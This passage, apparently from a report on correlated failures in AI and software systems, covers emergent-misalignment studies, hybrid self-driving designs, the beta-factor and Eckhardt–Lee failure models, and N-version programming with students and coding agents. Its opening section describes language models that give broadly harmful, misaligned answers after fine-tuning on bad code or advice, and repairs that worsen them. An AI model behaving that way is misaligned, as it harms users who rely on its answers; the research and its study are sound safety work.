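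This leaves open why the model changes so broadly when it could learn only to write bad code. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* shows that a model can learn a narrow solution if training adds a penalty based on differences in output probabilities. But the general solution fitted the training data better and was more stable when the researchers disturbed the model. Ordinary training rewards a good fit and does nothing to keep the change narrow, so it tends to find the general solution.

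*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea of a general evil persona. The researchers measured how close each test question was to the harmful training data in the original model's internal activity. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. Models that the researchers only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly.

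Training on bad medical advice also caused much less misalignment when Li and colleagues rewrote the advice as code without changing its content. They also tested a repair that removes one direction from a model's internal activity. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found in that model cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.28%. A repair that works after one kind of training can therefore do harm after another, even when both models have the same base model.

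Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of a model responsible for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one on bad medical advice, one on bad financial advice and one on bad advice about extreme sports. They then ranked the attention heads (the individual units of the attention components) in each copy. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three. Next, they replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

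| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These results suggest that much of the harm passes through a few places where an engineer could intervene, though they come from only nine questions. They do not settle the dispute with Li and colleagues, who found that the same three datasets are close together and insecure code is much farther away.

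The two accounts may be compatible, since a model could contain something like a toxic persona that becomes active mainly on questions resembling the harmful data. Either way, the distance result suggests where testers could look first. However, Li and colleagues found that adding random tokens to a question often changed how harmful the answers were, and distance did not predict these changes.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

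An *end-to-end* driving system learns to turn sensor data into a planned path or steering commands as a single task. Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, describe their systems this way. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that modules were "so much easier to debug" but that human values were hard to write into code. Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities.

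Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a hybrid of modular and integrated designs. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes three large parts. The first quickly combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The second, a model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets complicated scenes. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and plan a path. The parts exchange learned numbers and Waymo trains them together, but the system also produces a readable description of the objects and the road. A separate layer then checks each planned path.

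Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes how a company trains a system, not how many parts it has. A system can therefore have internal parts and still learn as a whole. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", so its design may be less uniform than Wayve describes.

Engineers cannot write a rule for every rare event on the road. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that networks trained on millions of hours of driving can respond sensibly to construction zones, emergency vehicles and odd pedestrian behaviour without specific rules. Waymo partly agrees. Its scene-reading model can recognise a burning vehicle ahead as a reason to turn round, even if the lane is clear. But Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that such models are too slow and too weak at judging space to control a car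 alone. Broad training helps a car understand an unusual scene, but reacting to a child who runs out from behind a parked car depends mainly on speed and precision.

If a modular car hits a cone, an engineer can check whether the perception module reported the cone. An engineer can do much the same with Waymo's readable outputs. If the cone is missing from them, the fault is probably in perception. If the cone is there, the fault is harder to locate, because the planner also receives learned numbers that nobody can read directly, and these may not match the readable description.

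Waymo's validation layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. This should stop some bad plans, whatever caused them. However, the component that plans the path also produces signals used to validate it. If the sensor data leads that component to miss an object, the validation layer could miss it too, unless it has other information about the road. Waymo also uses a program called the Critic to find bad driving, and warns that without a good critic, the driving system risks "grading its own homework". But the Critic and the driving system are both derived from the same model, so they may share some flaws.

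Nobody has published a fair comparison of the safety of these designs. Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. This is strong evidence for its whole operation but not for its architecture, because Waymo also differs from Tesla in its sensors, its maps and where its cars drive. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet the company's safety requirements. Waymo has tried both approaches, so its judgement deserves some weight. But it gave no figures, and Axios notes that stricter standards would favour Waymo over newer rivals.

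Academic tests do not fill the gap. *Lao Siji* (2026) compares several driving models in simulations built from real scenes, but all of its baselines are end-to-end models rather than conventional modular systems. One of them, UniAD, has separate stages for perception, prediction and planning, but its developers trained it towards the final plan. In the main simulation, the other vehicles also repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does, which Waymo considers inadequate for studying how traffic reacts.

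A fair test would compare both designs on the same rare events, with the same sensors, training data and computing power. Kapse also lists the lack of standard benchmarks as an obstacle. Until someone runs such a test, the case for hybrids rests mainly on easier inspection and on the experience of one company.

### Building boundaries into one network

Some researchers try to get the benefits of a single network while keeping parts of it separable. *Gradient Routing* (2024) presents a method for controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. During training, the signals that adjust the weights travel backwards through the network's connections. The method multiplies each signal by a number that depends on the training example, where 1 lets the signal through and 0 blocks it.

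A developer could, for example, allow passages about dangerous viruses to change only one region of the network, then delete that region after training. The method blocks only the learning signals. Information still flows forwards through every connection, so the rest of the network can use what the region has learned and may come to depend on it. Deleting the region could then damage other abilities. Some of the dangerous knowledge could also remain if other regions had learned it from unlabelled passages. Because the developer has to choose the boundary before training, the method suits known dangers better than unexpected flaws.

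*FlexOlmo* (2025) creates stronger boundaries between the experts in a mixture-of-experts model by training each one separately on one owner's data. The developers then combine the experts with a router that chooses between them by subject. A user can later remove an expert, along with the influence of its owner's data, without retraining the rest.

Separate training did not make the combined model worse in the developers' tests. Adding the other owners' experts to a general one trained on public data improved results by a relative 41% on average. The combined model also beat a standard mixture-of-experts model trained with the same amount of computation and no restrictions on its data. Removing an expert mainly means losing whatever it contributed. The EMO experiments showed that joint training can also produce fairly separable parts.

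FlexOlmo's experts are divided by who owns the training data, which helps if one owner's data turns out to be poisoned. An engineer could also switch off the experts one at a time to see which one causes a wrong answer. But removing any of the others would not fix a flaw in the general expert. There are also no readable messages between stages, so the division makes the model easier to repair but does not make its reasoning much easier to inspect.

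Adapters provide a more limited boundary. Removing the ones that Haseeb and Tahir trained would remove the misalignment, along with anything useful the adapters had learned.

### Modular, integrated and hybrid designs compared

In this table, a hybrid is a system that is trained as a whole but also has readable intermediate outputs, a separate safety check, or both.

| | Modular | Integrated | Hybrid |
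|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread** | Errors and missing information pass from one module to the next. Retraining one module leaves the others' weights unchanged. | Less information is lost between parts, but training on one task can change behaviour on unrelated ones. | Side effects can still spread through jointly trained weights. A separate check can stop some of the resulting bad outputs. |
| **Detection** | Engineers can inspect every interface, though a message may look valid when it is wrong or incomplete. | Testers rely mainly on final outputs and can miss failures that need a particular cue. Monitoring internal features may help. | Engineers can inspect the readable outputs, but these may not match the learned numbers that the next part uses. |
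| **Repair** | Engineers can often correct one module, then test how the others respond. | Retraining can hide a fault or cause a new one, so the whole system needs testing again. | A new rule in the safety check can block a known failure quickly. Removing its cause may still require retraining. |
| **Replacement** | A new module can fit if it keeps to the interface and the other modules do not depend on the old one's quirks. | Developers usually have to replace the whole model, unless they trained it to have removable parts. | The safety check is easy to replace. Jointly trained parts usually need retraining together. |

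## The mathematics of failing together

Suppose three systems each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are *independent*, learning that one system has failed does not change the chance that another has. The probabilities then multiply, so all three fail on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, inputs. Three identical copies fail together on the full 1%, which is 10,000 times as often. Most real groups of systems lie between these extremes. Engineers work out where a group lies mainly by counting the failures that come from shared parts or by estimating how much harder some inputs are than others.

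### The common-cause share

Designers of nuclear plants need to know how often a pump and its backup will fail together. They often use the *beta-factor model*, which assumes that a fraction b of each unit's failures, the *common-cause share*, come from a shared cause that makes every unit fail. The rest occur independently. In a literature review, Punnekkat and co-authors call the beta-factor model the de facto model for such failures because the safety standard IEC 61508 includes it.

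If three systems each fail with probability p, the probability that they all fail together is about

bp + ((1 − b)p)<sup>3</sup>

Here bp is the chance of a shared failure, and ((1 − b)p)<sup>3</sup> is the chance that three separate failures coincide. With p at 1%, the model gives these results:

| Common-cause share b | All three fail together | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1 |
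| 0.0001 | 0.0002% | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5,000 times |
| 1 (identical systems) | 1% | 10,000 times |

If just one failure in 10,000 has a shared cause, the probability of a joint failure doubles from one in a million to two in a million. Once b reaches 0.1, so that one failure in ten has a shared cause, chance coincidences account for less than a thousandth of joint failures.

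A majority vote among the three systems fails more often than all three fail together, because two wrong systems can outvote the correct one. With independent failures, at least two of the three are wrong on 0.03% of inputs. With b = 0.1, this rises to 0.12%, so sharing reduces the benefit of voting, but the vote still fails only about one-eighth as often as a single system.

Shared causes of failure raise the standard each part must meet. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes a hardware system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail on up to 1.8% of demands. With a realistic allowance for shared causes, each must fail on less than 0.5% of demands.

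### The same calculation for the four designs

The four cases in the opening section combined modular or integrated structure with shared or separate lineage. Suppose someone uses three products of each kind, and every product fails on 1% of inputs. For illustration, let b be 0.5 for products with a shared lineage and 0.1 for products with separate lineages, since even unrelated developers train on some of the same data. All three products then fail together at these rates:

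| | Shared lineage | Separate lineages |
|---|---|---|
| **Modular** | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| **Integrated** | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The two rows are identical because the formula contains nothing about internal structure. Modularity makes a difference only if it changes p or b.

Modularity can change b by letting developers share some parts and not others. Suppose a voice pipeline fails on 1% of inputs, with 0.2 percentage points coming from the speech recogniser, 0.7 from the language model and 0.1 from the voice. Three such products that share only the recogniser fail together on about 0.2% of inputs. If they share only the language model, they fail together on about 0.7%. Both groups share one module out of three, so the number of shared modules is a poor guide to b, which depends on how many of the failures come from those modules.

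Modularity can also lower p by making it possible to add a separate checker. Suppose the three products with b = 0.5 each add the same checker, which catches 80% of failures of both kinds. They then fail together on 0.1% of inputs instead of 0.5%. But if the checker has the same blind spot as the products, it may catch 80% of the separate failures and none of the shared ones. Each product's failure rate then falls from 1% to 0.6%, while all three still fail together on 0.5% of inputs.

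None of these figures includes failures that pass from one part to the next. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) excludes such cascades from its definition of common-cause events and says that analysts normally model them explicitly. Failures in which a recogniser misleads a language model therefore need a separate calculation, like the one for the five-stage chain.

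### Estimating b

Engineers estimate b from records of past failures. Suppose they test pairs of pumps and find 18 cases in which only one pump failed and one in which both did. That makes 20 pump failures, two of them shared, so b is 2/20, or 0.10.

This calculation assumes that the plants tested both pumps every time. If they tested one pump and tried the other only when the first failed, each test had one chance instead of two to reveal a separate failure, but would still have revealed a shared one. The estimate from the same records is then 1/19, or about 0.05. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that analysts usually do not know which procedure each plant followed, so the estimate can be off by a factor of two for this reason alone.

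The commission's guide also states that b does not appear to vary much between types of component. Yet Littlewood cites a range of 0.07 to 0.4 for the hardware values supported by some data, a nearly sixfold difference. Neither source gives a reason to expect b for AI models to fall within that range.

The value of b may also change as systems improve. Suppose three systems start with p = 1% and b = 0.1, so that 0.1% of inputs trigger a shared failure. Their developers then reduce the separate failures from 0.9% to 0.1% but find none of the shared ones. Each system now fails on only 0.2% of inputs, but b has risen to 0.5, and all three still fail together on 0.1%. Littlewood raises this possibility and finds little hard evidence for or against it in engineering. There is some evidence for it in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate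 models have more strongly correlated errors.

The model also assumes that a shared failure always reaches every system. According to the commission's guide, this is only slightly pessimistic for up to three or four units, but too pessimistic for larger groups. A more detailed version, the multiple Greek letter model, adds a parameter for the fraction of shared failures that spread beyond two units. If b is 0.1 and half of the shared failures reach all three systems, the joint rate is 0.05% instead of 0.1%. This version suits groups of AI models better, because an attack often works on only some of them, but it needs more data.

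### Why separately written programs fail together

The beta-factor model attributes joint failures to a shared part. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail together without one. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from one specification and the system takes a vote among the outputs. Its supporters hoped that teams working separately would produce programs that failed independently.

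Eckhardt and Lee imagined the population of programs that programmers might write for a given specification. They defined the *difficulty* d(x) of an input x as the fraction of those programs that fail on it. Littlewood gives the example of flight-control software, for which landing in severe wind shear is much harder to handle correctly than level flight in good weather.

Now pick two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the choice of the other. This is a mathematical version of teams that never communicate. The calculation has three steps:

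1. On a particular input x, each program fails with probability d(x), so both fail with probability d(x)<sup>2</sup>.
2. Over all inputs, weighted by how often users supply them, one program fails with probability p, the average of d. Both fail with a probability equal to the average of d<sup>2</sup>.
3. The variance of d is the average of (d − p)<sup>2</sup>. Expanding the square gives the average of d<sup>2</sup>, minus p<sup>2</sup>.

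Rearranging the last line gives their result:

probability that both fail = p<sup>2</sup> + variance of d

If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on the same input with probability p<sup>2</sup>. The actual probability is p<sup>2</sup> plus the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is positive unless every input is equally difficult. Separately written programs therefore fail together more often than independence predicts whenever difficulty varies, which it nearly always does in practice.

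For example, suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a difficulty of 0.1%, and the other 10% are hard, with a difficulty of 9.1%. A program fails on 1% of inputs on average. Two programs both fail on

0.9 × 0.001<sup>2</sup> + 0.1 × 0.091<sup>2</sup> = 0.000829

or about 0.083% of inputs. That is 8.3 times the 0.01% that independence predicts. The reason is that a failure is a clue to the kind of input. Hard inputs cause 91% of all failures, so once one program has failed, the input is probably hard, and the chance that the other fails too rises from 1% to 8.3%.

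The result depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, and a high failure rate alone does not make failures dependent. If every input had a difficulty of 30%, two programs would fail together 9% of the time, the rate expected if their failures were independent. Researchers have since tested the prediction on programs written by people, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tests it on programs written by AI agents.

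In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a program either always fails on an input or never does. A language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, but the result still holds. Littlewood extended Hughes's similar model for hardware to components that may fail in conditions where they worked before. The formula keeps the same form, with d as the average chance of failure under each set of conditions.

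### What more versions can achieve

Adding versions of a program reduces failures less than it would if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which a single program fails on 0.02% of inputs and no input causes more than a tenth of the possible programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in input difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate takes 17 programs.

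If more than half the programs in the population fail on an input, adding more votes makes the majority more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 60%, meaning that 60% of programs fail on each of them, and the rest cause no failures. One program fails on 0.6% of inputs, a vote among three fails on about 0.65%, and a vote among a very large number fails on nearly the full 1%. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting cannot do worse, on average, than a single program if no input has a difficulty above 50%.

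Repeated answers from one language model have the same problem. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses a standard formula for how many independent votes N correlated votes are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between any two votes. The paper measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among samples from a single model. At those values, ten answers are worth between 1.0 and 1.7 independent ones. The formula describes how much the vote count varies, so it does not directly give the accuracy of the vote, but it shows how little information the extra answers can add.

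Even the best way of combining different models has a limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, considered models that answer true-or-false questions. They gave each model a hidden score that depends partly on a factor common to all the models and partly on chance. A model answers wrongly when its score is too low. If each model is wrong with probability e, and the scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited number of models is

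Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(e) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 is below z. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the limit is 11.7%. Adding models averages out their individual luck but leaves the common factor untouched. This is a special case of Eckhardt and Lee's limit for large votes, because 11.7% is the fraction of questions that more than half of the models get wrong.

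A method that somehow recognised a correct answer whenever any model gave one could do better. It would still fail whenever every model was wrong, which happened 1.6% of the time for the 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

### When different methods find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from one population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) generalised their model to programs developed by different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own population of possible programs, so an input that is hard for one method can be easy for another.

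Let d<sub>A</sub>(x) and d<sub>B</sub>(x) be the difficulty of input x under methods A and B. A program from each fails on x with probability d<sub>A</sub>(x)d<sub>B</sub>(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

probability that both fail = p<sub>A</sub>p<sub>B</sub> + covariance of d<sub>A</sub> and d<sub>B</sub>

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, joint failures can be rarer than they would be if failures were independent.

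Take two methods that each have the difficulties of the earlier example, with a hard tenth of inputs and an easy nine-tenths. Only the overlap between their hard tenths changes:

| Part of A's hard inputs also hard for B | Both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.083% | 8.3 times |
| Half | 0.042% | 4.2 times |
| One tenth | 0.010% | The same |
| None | 0.0019% | About one fifth |

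If no input is hard for both methods, 80% of inputs are easy for both, 10% are hard only for A, and 10% are hard only for B. The probability that both methods fail is then 0.8 × 0.001<sup>2</sup> + 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.091 = 0.000019. Their failures are independent when one tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, which is the overlap expected by chance.

Mixing methods also has a smaller advantage that does not require negative covariance. Since (d<sub>A</sub> − d<sub>B</sub>)<sup>2</sup> cannot be negative, the average of d<sub>A</sub>d<sub>B</sub> is at most half the sum of the averages of d<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> and d<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup>. So if two A programs fail together as often as two B programs do, an A program and a B program will on average fail together no more often than either pair, and less often if the difficulties differ.

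This guarantee applies when the system works as long as one program does. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that it does not extend to majority votes among three programs, where mixing methods can make the result worse. It also does not apply if one method is much less reliable than the other. For example, if B programs fail on 10% of inputs, unrelated to the inputs A programs tend to fail on, an A and a B fail together on 0.1%. Two A programs fail together less often, on 0.083%, even though their failures are far from independent.

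The same formula describes a writer and a checker. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, one difficulty is the chance that a model writes a flaw, and the other is the chance that a checker misses it. A positive covariance means the checker tends to miss more flaws where the writer makes more. The paper's coincident-failure ratio compares the number of flaws that escape with the number expected if the writer and checker failed independently.

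### From averages to a particular system

These results are averages over all the programs that developers might have written, but a customer receives particular programs. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with four possible programs and five possible inputs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, and a randomly chosen pair fails together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as independence predicts. Two of the four programs fail on exactly the same inputs, so pairing them brings no benefit, and they fail together 0.85% of the time. Other pairs never fail together. The average helps developers decide whether to build two versions, but it does not show how good the finished pair is.

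Difficulty is hard to measure because estimating d(x) takes many separately written programs, and companies could rarely afford more than two or three. AI models make this cheaper, since a developer can use one to generate hundreds of versions, but these show only which inputs are difficult for that model.

Testers can estimate the rate of joint failure more accurately by sorting inputs into groups and measuring each system's failure rate in each group. In the example with easy and hard inputs, multiplying the overall rates gives 0.01%, while multiplying the rates within each group and then averaging gives the correct 0.083%. In practice, difficulty will usually vary within the groups too, so the real rate is probably higher than the grouped figure. Littlewood and colleagues therefore treat that figure as the lowest rate a developer may claim.

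The alternative is to test the complete combination. To be 99% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 4,600 representative inputs without a failure. Confirming the one-in-a-million rate of three independent systems with the same confidence takes about 4.6 million. An ordinary benchmark with a few thousand questions can show that systems fail together too often, but it cannot confirm a rate that low.

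The choice of summary statistic also affects how serious the dependence looks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines *redundancy effectiveness* as the fraction of the gain expected under independence that voting delivers. In the easy-and-hard example, a vote among three programs from the same population fails on 0.23% of inputs, compared with 1% for one program and 0.03% under independence. Voting delivers 79% of the expected gain but fails nearly eight times as often as predicted. A developer who wants fewer errors may care about the 79%, while someone certifying a safety-critical system needs to know how far the failure rate exceeds the prediction.

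Two models can agree on how often two programs fail together and still disagree about three. In that example, a beta-factor model with b = 0.074 gives the same 0.083% for two programs as the difficulty model. For three programs, it gives a joint failure rate of about 0.075% of inputs, while the difficulty model gives 0.0075%. The rates differ tenfold because, in the beta-factor model, whatever makes two programs fail together also makes the third fail. Someone who relies on three systems therefore has to measure how often all three fail together, since this can't be worked out from the failure rates of pairs.

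All these calculations assume that inputs arrive as they do in ordinary use, but an attacker can choose them. An attacker who sent only inputs from the hard tenth would make two programs fail together on 0.83% of attempts instead of 0.083%. If the attacker finds one input that defeats both programs, and each program always responds to it in the same way, they will fail together every time it is sent, however small b or the covariance was in testing.

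## Do separately written programs fail separately?

A system that runs one program on three machines can keep working if any one machine breaks down. It has no protection against a mistake in the program because, as Avižienis pointed out in *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990), copying software also copies its faults. N-version programming instead takes a vote among programs that separate teams wrote.

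Researchers tested programs written separately by students in the 1980s and repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in 2026. Both times, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, but voting on their outputs still reduced the number of wrong answers.

### The case for separate teams

In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended that separate people do the same calculation, preferably by different methods. Avižienis and his group at UCLA began developing a similar procedure for software in 1975. Their "fundamental conjecture" was that if teams worked independently, two programs would be much less likely to contain the same fault.

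Much of the procedure is meant to keep the teams apart. They are not allowed to talk to one another, so they send written questions to a coordinating team, which keeps the messages so that it can later trace how a mistake passed between teams. A project can also require the teams to differ in training, algorithms, programming languages, tools or testing methods. But the teams usually work from the same specification, which Avižienis calls the "hard core" of the method because its defects can mislead all of them.

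Engineers put the method into safety-critical systems before anyone had properly tested the conjecture. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed. A system with two programs can't correct a mistake by majority vote, but it can detect one unless both programs make it.

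### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, under instructions not to discuss the task with each other. Each program used up to 100 simulated radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the results into 241 yes-or-no outputs. A program failed if it crashed or if any of its outputs differed from that of a well-tested reference program.

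Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs, which they considered equivalent to about 20 years of use.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 17 others failed on fewer than 0.1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. The excess was far too large to be chance. Similar teaching at one university does not explain it, because all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had identified involved programs from both universities.

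Four students had their programs compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes near 0°, so a comparison with limited precision can treat different angles as equal. This fault made two or more of the four programs fail on the same input only eight times. Other students, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, looked for an angle of 0° and forgot about 180°. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another fail on 37 of those.

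Programs with the same fault can fail on different inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently unrelated mistakes can also cause correlated failures, because some inputs were difficult in several parts of the problem. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory that separately written programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

### The defenders' objections

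Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not used N-version programming properly. They said the students who wrote the programs had followed a casual process with too little testing, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They cited a UCLA experiment in which six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

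In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. Tests after acceptance found five more faults in the UCLA programs, including a second pair of identical faults. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which Kelly took part, had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

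Joseph also objected that several programs can fail on the same input in different ways, and that a vote produces a wrong answer only if most of them give the same wrong answer. The objection matters less for yes-or-no outputs, which can be wrong in only one way. A student at Virginia repeated the votes separately for each output, and the results did not change.

Knight and Leveson were right that separately written programs don't fail independently, and their critics had no data to show otherwise. But the critics were partly right about the development process. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a later flight-control experiment that used an improved version of the UCLA procedure. After the first round of acceptance tests, an average vote among three programs failed about one-thirteenth as often as a single program. After the second round, 11 of the 12 programs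 had no known faults.

Bishop also suggests that the missile task may be close to a worst case. Many of its outputs are true if any one of several conditions is true, so when one condition is true, a mistake about another has no effect. Suppose two programs make internal mistakes independently, each on 1% of inputs, and the other conditions allow a mistake to change the output on only one input in ten. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If these failures were independent, both programs would fail together on 0.0001% of inputs. But that tenth of inputs is the same for both programs, so they fail together on 0.001%, ten times as often.

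According to Bishop, this effect could multiply joint failures on the missile task by ten or even a hundred, enough to account for the excess that Knight and Leveson found. But it cannot be the only cause of dependence. Mistakes in the NASA programs had little chance of being hidden this way, and a vote among three of the programs still failed about a quarter as often as a single program.

### Mistakes in the specification

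Knight and Leveson believed that none of the faults their programs shared came from the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. But in most of the early experiments, according to Bishop, the specification was the main source of shared faults. One German project on reactor safety found 104 faults, 12 of them from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only two of the 12 specification faults, so 10 of the 18 that remained came from the specification. A likely reason is that people who write tests from a faulty specification can misunderstand it in the same way as the programmers.

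Teams sometimes misread the same specification in different ways. In a project with teams in England, Norway and Finland, every fault that remained came from omissions and ambiguities in the specification. Five of these faults each affected only one of the three programs, so the other two could outvote it. Two more each affected two programs, which could then outvote the correct one.

Developers can reduce this risk by asking teams to report unclear passages and sending every correction to all of them. But even a clear specification can describe the wrong behavior. Every team that follows it correctly will then write a program with that behavior, and a vote among those programs will not reveal the mistake.

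### Can voting pay without independence?

In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) argued that voting is worth paying for even when failures are correlated, especially where a failure would be costly. Voting among three programs of ordinary quality is the better choice if it results in fewer failures than a single program developed with the same total effort.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, examined this argument using Knight and Leveson's data. On average, a single program failed on 698 of the million inputs and a vote among three programs failed on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1, so correlation removed most of the theoretical benefit but left a large one. Part of that remaining benefit came from protection against one bad program, which accounted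 for about half of all the failures. Without that program, the improvement was 11-fold.

Hatton also expected voting to become more worthwhile as the required reliability rose. In the NASA data, voting helped less when the programs were more reliable. Under one set of operating conditions, a single program failed about 29,000 times per million inputs, and voting cut this by a factor of 12. Under another, a single program failed only 38 times per million, and voting halved the number. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that the benefit could grow or shrink as programs improve, so developers cannot take it for granted.

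### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Coding agents have made extra versions easy enough to produce that the experiment can be repeated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus gave the missile specification from 1986 to agents from five product families, which ran 23 models in total. Each combination of agent and model wrote one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69.

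Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the other 21 attempts never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers. The researchers then ran the 48 passing programs on a million random inputs. The table compares these programs with the students' programs. Its last row is calculated from the failure rates in each experiment.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
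|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 127 | About 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures of a vote among three | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 1.1 | About 0.3 |

Most of the agents' shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are nearly in a line. A circle of radius 5 encloses them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program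 with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

The mistake affected so few inputs that the acceptance tests usually missed it. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million, as many of these did, has only an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests.

The researchers blame the specification for mistakes in two other conditions, which involve comparing angles. Its wording allows two calculations that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers with the limited-precision comparison that the task requires. Knight and Leveson had found no ambiguity behind the common faults in their own experiment. The circle mistake is harder to blame on the specification, because the circle question has only one correct answer, although an explicit warning about nearly straight triangles might have prevented the mistake.

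Using different languages and agents did little to make programs fail on different inputs. Programs in each of the three languages failed together on 419 inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent family and 55% of pairs from different families. But the mistake was avoidable, since none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

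### Why the shared mistake survived the vote

The researchers simulated a vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group failed on 419. When the worst program alone made a mistake, the other two programs in its group outvoted it. They could not do so if one of them made the same mistake, which may explain the 419 failures.

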